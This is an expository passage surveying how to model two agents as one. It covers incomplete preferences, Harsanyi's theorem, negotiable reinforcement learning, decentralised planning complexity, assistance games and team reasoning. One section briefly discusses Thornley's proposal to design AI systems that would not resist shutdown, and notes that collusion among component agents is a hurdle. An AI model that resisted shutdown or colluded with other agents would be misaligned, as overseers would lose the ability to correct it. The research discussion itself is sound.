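The contract assumes that John and David agree about which swaps are likely. Suppose David still thinks there is a 20% chance of starting with mushroom, but John thinks it is 60%. John now expects to give up mushroom often and to receive pepperoni rarely, so he will sign only if David's promise is at least 3/4 as likely to bind as his own. David will sign only if his promise is at most half as likely to bind as John's, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell mention that people with different beliefs can also bet with each other or buy insurance, which might rescue the argument.

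It also assumes that someone will enforce the contract. In the one-swap version, whoever has to keep a promise loses by keeping it. John drops from 2 to 1, or David from 3 to 2. In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, other readers added that contracts can be expensive to write and that private information can block deals that would benefit both sides. One raised irreversible decisions, such as which of two people to rescue. Wentworth agreed that the argument may fail if the swaps it relies on will never come up.

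The strangest assumption is that John and David plan ahead when they sign a contract but not when they trade. At each swap they compare only the two pizzas in front of them. If they planned ahead, they would sometimes accept a worse pizza to trade it later. For example, mushroom would be worth having if the town were full of vegetarians offering sausage for it. Its value would fall as closing time approached, so the pair would need to contract over a whole policy rather than a fixed ranking of toppings. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and point out that the combination does arise when a designer, or evolution, sets an agent's preferences in advance.

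### Can an agent keep its gaps without losing out?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that would not resist being shut down, which gave him a reason to contest the argument. He replied that the losses come from vetoing one swap at a time, and that a rule he calls the *Caprice Rule* avoids them. Under this rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence would do at least as well on all the agent's rankings and better on one. The agent then picks freely among the remaining sequences.

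Suppose an agent holding mushroom can get pepperoni only by first taking anchovy. If it knows this, the rule forbids it to keep mushroom, because pepperoni is available and is better on both rankings. It takes the anchovy and may then stop or go on to pepperoni. It has avoided the loss without ranking anchovy against pepperoni. If it does not know it can get pepperoni, it may keep the mushroom, but then it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences.

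Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will encounter. Thornley replied that the agent can treat its uncertain prospects as lotteries and apply the same rule to them. For a single agent, I find it hard to see a gap in this reply.

This is harder for two separate people than for a single agent with two rankings, which can accept either outcome. If John allows the anchovy, David is happy to stop there, and John ends up with a 1 when he could have kept a 2. John will want a promise from David first, so they need the contract again.

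*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's idea into theorems. Under its rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent rejects any plan that it likes less than another plan still open to it, or that was worse than an available alternative at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The post also shows that such an agent's gaps would not all close as it made more choices. If the agent discovers that its choices continue further than it thought, some gaps can close if it also finds new outcomes, but otherwise none do.

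Wentworth objected that what matters is how the agent behaves, and that once it has settled on a plan, it acts as though it had a complete ranking. The post's author replied that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a fixed preference. The author also conceded that a group made of several agents is a different case from a single agent with gaps in its preferences, and that collusion among the members looks like the main initial hurdle to building an agent this way.

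This concession matters more than the theorems to someone modelling two real agents. Incomplete preferences are not irrational in themselves, so the modeller doesn't have to complete them. But two agents who share beliefs and can make binding commitments have a reason to trade vetoes, and a model that keeps their vetoes will underestimate how well they do.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A modeller who wants a complete ranking from the start can add up the agents' payoffs with weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain premises, this is the only way to get one:

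- Each agent ranks lotteries by expected payoff. Its ranking therefore has no gaps or cycles, and mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries does not change which one it prefers.
- The joint system also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some payoff of its own.
- If both agents find one lottery at least as good as another, so does the joint system. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the joint system.
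- Everyone agrees on the odds.

It follows that the joint system's payoff, apart from an optional constant, is

weight 1 × agent 1's payoff + weight 2 × agent 2's payoff,

with both weights above zero. The second premise is where the theorem parts company with the unanimity rule, which leaves gaps.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we set each one's payoff at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. If Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her payoff from an apple is 0.6. Suppose Bob's payoff from a strawberry, measured the same way, is 0.8. We want to find the joint system's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

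Suppose the joint system scores two bananas at 1, two coconuts at 0, and one of each at 0.5, no matter who gets which. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's preferences matter. She places an apple 60% of the way from a coconut to a banana, so an apple for her scores 60% of 0.5, or 0.3. Likewise, Bob places a strawberry 80% of the way from a coconut to a banana, so a strawberry for him scores 0.4 when Ann gets a coconut.

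In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has a 50% chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so each is indifferent between the tosses, and by the third premise so is the joint system. The second toss is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.35. The first must be worth 0.35 too, so giving both of them their fruit scores 0.7, the sum of 0.3 and 0.4.

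Some critics reject this last step. In the first toss, Ann and Bob always do well or badly together, while in the second, one of them always loses out. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first, and so may accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. Others reject the rule about mixing in a third prospect. With equal weights, tossing a coin for a single banana scores 0.5, the same as handing it to Ann, although the toss seems fairer.

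Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) discuss in a defence of Harsanyi. The payoffs in the theorem represent how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are, so the sum of the payoffs may not measure their total welfare. This objection matters a great deal in ethics but less to someone planning for two warehouse robots, who only needs a consistent objective that matches the robots' preferences whenever they agree.

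The third premise need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an objective which only slightly violates unanimity is still close to a weighted sum.

### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the fruit example, we assumed that a banana for Ann was worth as much as a banana for Bob. The payoff scales are arbitrary, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem therefore could not give equal weights unless the size of the payoff numbers meant something.

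The weights can decide the result. For John and David, the ranking of the three middle toppings depends on John's share of the total weight:

| John's share of the weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Above 2/3 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

Pepperoni beats mushroom in every row. This is the unanimity rule in another form, since both agents prefer an outcome exactly when it wins under every possible set of weights. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) covers the more general case in which the individuals' own preferences are incomplete. The group then has a set of objectives, each a weighted sum. A modeller who cannot defend one set of weights can therefore try a range of them and keep the conclusions that hold under all of them.

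Several recent papers add premises that fix the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) derives equal weights by adding impartiality, which means that swapping the two agents' payoffs makes no difference. That result helps only if the payoffs are already on comparable scales. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from the agents' preferences over lotteries alone, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives axioms that lead to equal weights relative to the menu of options.

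One simple way to use the menu is to score each agent's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, then add the two scores. For the hot-dog vendors, the two ways of splitting the sites tie at 1.25. Now suppose we add a fifth option that would pay the second vendor $440 and the first nothing. The second vendor's other profits are then scored against a higher maximum, and giving the first vendor the beach wins with 1.1, against 0.8 for the reverse and 1 for the new option. Adding an option that the pair does not choose has broken the tie, so anyone who takes the weights from the menu needs a good reason for which options are on it.

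### When the agents hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth premise, that everyone agrees on the odds, is often false. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what happens to the weights when it is. Critch mainly wanted to know how two countries or companies might share control of a powerful AI system, but his example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a payoff of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, whatever the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

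Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No fixed weights can produce it. The robot always gives Alice the cake if her share of the weight is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if her share is below 1/3, and always splits it in between.

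Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must use each agent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent. It must also multiply each agent's starting weight by the probability which that agent gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the new weights are

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1 = 9 : 1.

Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If a second, independent event went the same way, the weights would become 81 to 1.

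Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice thinks it is nine times as likely to be red as green, so what happens to a red cake matters nine times as much to her. Bob thinks the opposite. Each gives up influence in the case they consider unlikely in return for influence in the case they expect. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor and their ratio would stay constant, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

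The result does not show that this plan is wise. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, Alice and Bob will average 15 each from the bet, when they could have had 20 each by splitting the cake. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about how likely each colour is.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this by requiring the joint system to follow the agents' unanimous preferences only where they also agree on the probabilities. The joint system then averages their payoffs and, separately, their beliefs. With equal weights, it would assign red and green the same probability and split the cake. Critch's rule suits agents who insist on relying on their own judgement, but a planner who suspects that both are overconfident has reason to average instead.

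Critch also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she should try to learn from him before she bets against him. They may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or how much they care. Pareto optimality is also a weak test, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can pass it.

### Would the loser still accept the arrangement?

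Once the cake has turned out red, Bob gets nothing. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, judge whether a policy is Pareto optimal before the robot has acted, when Bob still expected 27. That expectation was a good reason to sign the contract, but it gives him no reason to keep to it after he learns the cake is red. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that the benefits depend on both sides remaining willing to uphold the contract after they have settled their bets.

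Bob's change of mind doesn't matter if neither of them can reprogram the robot, but it does if he can leave and take something with him. The problem grows over a long collaboration, because an agent whose forecasts keep failing will end up with a weight close to zero and have less and less to lose by leaving.

Alice and Bob can make a smaller bet instead. Suppose either of them could get a payoff of 10 by walking out after losing. They could tell the robot to toss a coin once it has seen the colour, and to give the winner the whole cake on heads but split it on tails. The loser then expects 0.5 × 20 = 10 and gains nothing by leaving before the toss. Each expects 23.5 at the outset, less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from splitting the cake. The coin toss has to be binding too, because a loser who sees heads would again prefer to walk out.

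## Computing the best joint plan

Once the modeller has chosen an objective, how hard it is to compute the best joint policy depends mainly on what each agent knows. If both agents see everything, a standard method for a single decision-maker works almost unchanged. If each agent has private information, even small problems can become impossible to solve exactly. There are shortcuts when the agents share most of what they know or when only one has private information.

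### When both agents see everything

A *Markov decision process* is the usual model of one agent that acts repeatedly. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how it reached that state. To model a pair, we replace individual actions with joint actions, which combine one action from each agent. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) call the result a centralised "hive mind" in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

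The value of a state, V, is the most that the pair can expect to earn from that state onwards. It satisfies the equation

V(state) = the highest, over all joint actions, of [reward + discount × average V(next state)].

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose two people are carrying a table up two flights of stairs, and each can walk or hurry. If both walk, they climb one flight per step. If both hurry from the bottom, they have an 80% chance of reaching the top in one step and a 20% chance of dropping and breaking the table. If only one hurries, they always drop it. Reaching the top is worth 10, and the discount is 0.9 per step. On the landing, walking takes them to the top, so V(landing) = 10. At the bottom, walking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and hurrying is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so they should walk. With a discount of 0.7, walking would be worth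 only 7, so they should hurry.

The equation makes it unnecessary to compare every joint policy. With ten states and four joint actions, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, joint policies that assign one joint action to each state. Each pass through the equation compares only four joint actions in each of the ten states, and the values converge after enough passes. If several joint policies tie for best, the joint system can use any of them, but two separate agents might choose different ones.

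The number of joint actions can still be a problem, because it is the product of the number of actions each agent has. Two agents with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, and five such agents have 100,000.

### Why private information makes planning harder

A single agent that sees only part of the world can plan by keeping a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updating it after every observation. The belief sums up everything relevant the agent has seen, so the agent can treat it as the state and use the same value equation. This model is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

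Two agents who see different things generally have no single belief that serves this purpose, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out. Mahajan and Mannan explain in *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) that what one agent can expect from an action depends on the rule the other follows, so we cannot find the best action for one agent without also settling the other's rule.

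*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a *decentralised* version of the problem. The agents share one reward, and the reward and the next state both depend on the joint action. After each step, each agent receives its own observation. A *local policy* specifies one agent's action after every sequence of observations it might receive, and a joint policy is a pair of local policies. A central planner can work out both local policies in advance, but each agent must then act on its own observations alone.

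The number of joint policies grows extremely fast. Suppose each agent receives one private bit before each action and always has two actions to choose from:

| Steps | Possible histories per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 268,435,456 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 10^18 |

Each extra step roughly doubles the number of histories, and each extra history doubles the number of local policies.

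Bernstein and colleagues compare how hard it is to plan for one agent and for several. For one agent that sees everything, we can find the best policy in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent that sees only part of the world, the known exact methods take exponential time. With two or more agents who observe different things, the problem is complete for a class called NEXP. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions we can check in exponential time, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that exact methods need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is how fast the last column of the table grows.

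The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which is to decide whether a huge grid can be filled with several types of tile, given rules about which types can be neighbours. In the corresponding game, each agent learns the position of one random square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent has. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the top left corner. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

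The game is short because it gives the agents their coordinates in binary. Choosing both positions on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes 40 steps, but the agents need a tiling of the whole grid, which has more than a million squares. A single agent that knew both positions would need only two tiles that fit. The two agents have the same goal, so the difficulty comes entirely from their separate information.

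This is a worst-case result, and some problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers pairs whose observations together reveal the full state. If neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world or what the other observes, the problem drops to NP-complete, meaning we can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may be slow. If such a pair also has a single goal state to reach and every action costs the same, we can find the best joint policy in polynomial time. Having a goal state without this independence doesn't make the problem easier.

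### Planning through a coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how to treat the two agents as one again by imagining a *coordinator* that sees only what both agents know. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on its private information. It cannot choose the action directly, because the right action may depend on something only that agent has seen.

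We can try this on a simplified version of an example from Mahajan and Mannan, in which two devices share a radio channel. Each device knows whether it has a message waiting, but not whether the other does. A message gets through only if exactly one device transmits. A device with no message can still transmit, but this only blocks the channel. Both devices know whether it is a quiet hour, when each has a message with probability 30%, or a busy hour, when that probability is 80%.

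A device has one private bit and two actions, so it has four possible rules: never transmit, always transmit, transmit if it has a message, or transmit if it has none. The coordinator therefore chooses among 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules. These are the chances that a message gets through:

| One device transmits | The other transmits | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it has a message | If it has a message | 42% | 32% |
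| If it has a message | Never | 30% | 80% |
| Always | Never | 30% | 80% |
| Always | If it has a message | 21% | 16% |
| If it has a message | If it has no message | 9% | 64% |
| Always | If it has no message | 9% | 64% |

The remaining pairs either swap the two devices' roles or never get a message through. In a quiet hour, both devices should transmit when they have a message. In a busy hour, their messages would collide too often, so one device should stay silent, even though the devices are identical and the silent one's messages will never get through.

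The coordinator compares 16 pairs for each kind of hour, or 32 in all. Without the coordinator, we would have to compare pairs of complete plans. A complete plan covers four situations (quiet or busy, with or without a message), so each device has 2^4 = 16 plans and the two devices have 256 pairs of plans. Nayyar and colleagues give the same count for their example.

If one agent could see both queues, it would get a message through 51% of the time in a quiet hour and 96% of the time in a busy one. A modeller who treated the two devices as one agent, forgetting that each sees only its own queue, would therefore overestimate their success by 9 percentage points in a quiet hour and 16 in a busy one.

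When the interaction lasts for several steps, the method has five stages:

1. Separate what both agents know from what only one of them knows. The coordinator sees only the common part.
2. Treat the coordinator as a single agent that sees part of the world. The state hidden from it includes both agents' private information, its action is a pair of rules, and it observes whatever the agents newly share after each step.
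3. Solve the coordinator's problem backwards from the last step, finding the best pair of rules for each belief that it might hold.
4. Check that nothing has been lost. Any pair of local policies corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected result, and the reverse is also true.
5. Give each agent its half of the solution, which tells it how to act on its private information and the common belief.

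Suppose each device can also see whether the other has just transmitted. In a quiet hour, both follow the rule of transmitting if they have a message. If they collide, each knows that the other has a message, so the coordinator can let one transmit while the other waits, and a message is certain to get through. If device 1 stays silent, device 2 learns that device 1 had no message. Device 2 would learn nothing from this silence if device 1's rule were never to transmit. The coordinator therefore has to keep track of the rules as well as the actions.

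The agents don't need a separate coordinator, because both have all the information it would use. In Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, each agent runs its own copy of the coordinator's calculation. The calculation uses random simulations, so the agents share a random number generator to keep their copies identical.

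A simpler approach is to improve one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swap, and repeat until neither agent can do better alone. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this can stop before reaching the best joint policy. Suppose that in a quiet hour device 1 always transmits and device 2 never does. They succeed 30% of the time. Neither can raise this by changing only its own rule, but they could reach 42% by changing both rules at once.

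The coordinator's problem can still be far too large to solve. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of rules for one agent is its number of actions raised to the power of its number of possible private memories. A device that has two actions and remembers ten private bits has 1,024 possible memories, and so 2^1,024 possible rules. The method therefore works best when the agents share most of what they see, even after a delay.

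### When only the person has private information

The coordinator's problem is much smaller if only one agent has private information and that information never changes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person and a robot in this position. Their model is now usually called an *assistance game*. It consists of:

- a set of world states, which both can see;
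- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action;
- a set of possible goals, written θ (theta), of which only the person knows the true one;
- a reward that depends on the state, the joint action and θ, and that both receive;
- the starting probabilities of the states and goals, which both know, and a discount.

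The person and the robot also see each other's actions. The robot's payoff is assumed to be the person's actual reward, so the robot has a reason to learn what the person wants and the person has a reason to teach it. Real systems may not meet this assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the coordinator method and prove that the resulting single-agent problem has

number of world states × number of possible goals

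hidden states. With 100 world states and five possible goals, there are 500. In the general problem, the hidden state also includes everything that each agent has privately observed, so it keeps growing. The person and the robot therefore have a best joint policy that depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about the goal.

This is the best they could do if they agreed on a joint policy before the person learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats both as programmable, which is clearly unrealistic for the person.

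### Why acting as if alone teaches the robot badly

Many methods for learning from people assume that a person does the task as well as possible, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an office-supplies example to show why acting this way may not be the best way to teach. The person first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

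The robot should act on its average estimate of θ. Making 50 of each is always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its estimate is above 5/9. By the same reasoning, it should make only staples if its estimate is below 4/9.

Suppose θ is 0.51. A person acting as if alone makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. The robot can infer only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person had given up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

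The person should make one of each item when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). If the person makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90, the total is worth 92θ. If the person makes one of each item and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51, which is more than 92θ when θ is below 51/92. The lower limit follows by symmetry. A person acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

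In this example, teaching brings only a small benefit on average. The pair can expect 69 if the person acts as if alone and 69.27 if the person teaches. They could expect 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start, so teaching removes nearly all of the small loss caused by the robot's ignorance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after those chosen only to score well. In one case, the demonstrator who aimed to score well went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas.

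### Solving assistance games faster

The reduced problem still gives the coordinator too many choices. At each step, it must choose an action for the robot and a rule that specifies the person's action for each possible goal. If the robot and the person each have three actions and there are six possible goals, the coordinator has 3^6 × 3 = 2,187 choices at each step.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut this to the robot's three actions. The person knows the goal and can see everything else. Once we fix how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, we can calculate the person's best action for each goal directly. We can then discard the person's other rules without losing the best joint policy.

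The new method was tested on a cooking game in which only the person knows the recipe and each cook can add an ingredient or wait. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard exact method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The solutions included signals that nobody had programmed. In one game, a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. A person who wants soup starts with a tomato, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. The robot can infer the sandwich from this apparently wasted turn, because someone who wanted soup would have picked a tomato. With three ingredients, the best joint policy always produced the right meal, while a pair in which the person acted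 as if alone failed up to half the time.

The method can also allow for people who make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to choose better actions. In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time if the person taught, even when the person sometimes made mistakes. If the person acted as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time without mistakes and about 40% with them.

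Lazarski and Fisac show that some assistance games are simpler still. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only the person knows which shape is the goal, and the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants A must place a block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to start with either position. After seeing a block at the side, the robot raises the probability of A only to

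(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is sure that the goal is B and puts its block at the side. A person who wants A therefore gets B whatever they do.

The problem disappears if a person who wants B always starts on top. This doesn't make B harder to build, since it can be built in either order, and a block at the side now always means A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever each goal has its own signal of this kind and signalling doesn't make the goal harder to achieve, one round of reasoning about how the other agent will respond gives the best joint policy. Their method also checks whether a game meets these conditions. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each agent. It does not yet cover games in which one action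 is the best signal for several goals.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The games that these methods solved had only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees the plan of the house, but both players can move around and place or remove blocks. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each incorrect one. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, so there are more than 400 million joint actions, although most are impossible at any given moment.

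Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of how people build. This is one round of improving one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed. They did not try to find the best joint policy, so the pair might have done better if the person had built differently.

The assistant was first trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Most of its early changes were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The new method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The method then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go, and scores each move by averaging over the predicted goals.

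They tested the assistants with a simulated person, on 1,000 runs using houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The results also depended on how the person was modelled. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real people's actions poorly. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning built as fast as people did and generally produced the best assistants. With a person simulated by this combined model, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

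Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

### Goals stated in ordinary language

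Unlike a Minecraft house, most requests to an AI assistant cannot be laid out on a grid. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, changing preferences that people express in conversation, and proposes a version that can. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that existing methods for solving assistance games do not work when people state their goals in ordinary language.

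The REVOIR method looks only one step ahead. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better the assistant would do after hearing it. The assistant asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

The robot in the office-supplies example could use the same reasoning. If it knows nothing about θ, it makes 50 of each item, worth 50. If it could ask for the exact value of θ, its expected value would rise to about 67.8, so it should ask if doing so takes away less than 17.8 of that value. But if it already knows that θ is above 0.6, it will make 90 paperclips whatever the answer, so asking gains nothing. A robot designed simply to reduce uncertainty could still ask.

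Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. The users in both tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can fail to ask a question that would be useful only in combination with a later one.

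## Carrying out the plan when each agent decides alone

Two agents with the same goal can each work out a best joint plan and still fail, because there may be several best plans and each agent may pick a different one. In a busy hour, for example, one of the two radio devices should stay silent, but it can be either one. Suppose each device picks one of these two plans at random and follows its own half. Half the time they pick the same plan, and a message gets through 80% of the time. A quarter of the time both stay silent. In the remaining quarter, both transmit whenever they have a message, which works 32% of the time. Their average success rate is

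0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 0% + 0.25 × 32% = 48%.

If both devices follow the same rule and randomise separately, they can't do better than 50%. To do better, they need something that tells them apart, such as serial numbers. With the rule "the lower number transmits", they reach 80% again.

Having a single best plan does not entirely solve the problem either, as Hi-Lo shows.

### Why best responses do not select High

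Suppose the row player thinks the column player will choose High with probability p. The row player's expected payoff is then 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better only if p is above 1/3. Standard game theory identifies the best response to a belief about the column player, but it does not determine that belief here, since both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid argument derives the choice of High from the players' rationality, even when that rationality is common knowledge. Yet the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose High.

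A player with no information about the other's choice can't justify choosing High by treating the other's two options as equally likely. On that assumption, High has an average payoff of 1 and Low has 0.5. But as Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, if this argument were sound, the other player could use it too and would certainly choose High, which contradicts the assumption.

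Caring about the other player doesn't help agents coordinate in Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman consider agents who maximise a weighted average of their own payoff and their partner's. Because the two players' payoffs are always equal, the weights don't change the average, and the agents still face the same game.

Averaging the payoffs of agents who disagree can even create this problem. Gold and Sugden give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each agent 8 and mutual defection pays 6, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The average payoffs are 8, 6 and 5 respectively. If both agents now try to maximise the average, they no longer compete, but they still have to coordinate, because cooperating is better only if the other is more than 25% likely to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, averaging is enough by itself, because one agent cooperating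 alone raises the average from 1 to 2.5.

Talking beforehand solves Hi-Lo, since a player who means to choose Low has no reason to announce High, but it may not solve a Stag Hunt. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. A hunter who plans to go for hare still wants the other to go for stag, because 8 is more than 7. A hunter would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they planned to do, so the other learns nothing from the promise. Gold and Colman report that this argument persuaded John Harsanyi to abandon a principle he had proposed with Reinhard Selten, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

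### Team reasoning, premise by premise

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, among others, used team reasoning, which begins with the question "what should we do?", to explain how people solve Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden set it out as an argument that either agent can use:

1. I am a member of this pair.
2. It is common knowledge between us that we both identify with the pair.
3. It is common knowledge between us that we both want the pair's payoff to be as high as possible.
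4. It is common knowledge between us that one joint action gives the pair a higher payoff than any other.

An agent *identifies* with the pair when it thinks of the pair as a single agent pursuing a single objective. It then concludes that it should do its part of the joint action that best serves that objective. In Hi-Lo, the pair's payoff is the payoff that both players receive, so each concludes that it should choose High.

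Each player first selects a joint action and then derives their own choice from it, so the argument needs no premise predicting what the other player will do. It also covers ordinary individual decisions, because when the group has only one member, the conclusion is that this member should take whichever action is best.

The fourth premise requires a single best joint action. The radio devices have two, so they cannot use the argument to decide what to do, and Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do in such cases.

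In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent can apparently reach two incompatible conclusions: "I should defect" and "we should not both defect". Gold and Sugden reply that the first conclusion rests on the assumption that the individual is the agent, and the second on the assumption that the pair is, and that nobody can reason in both ways at once.

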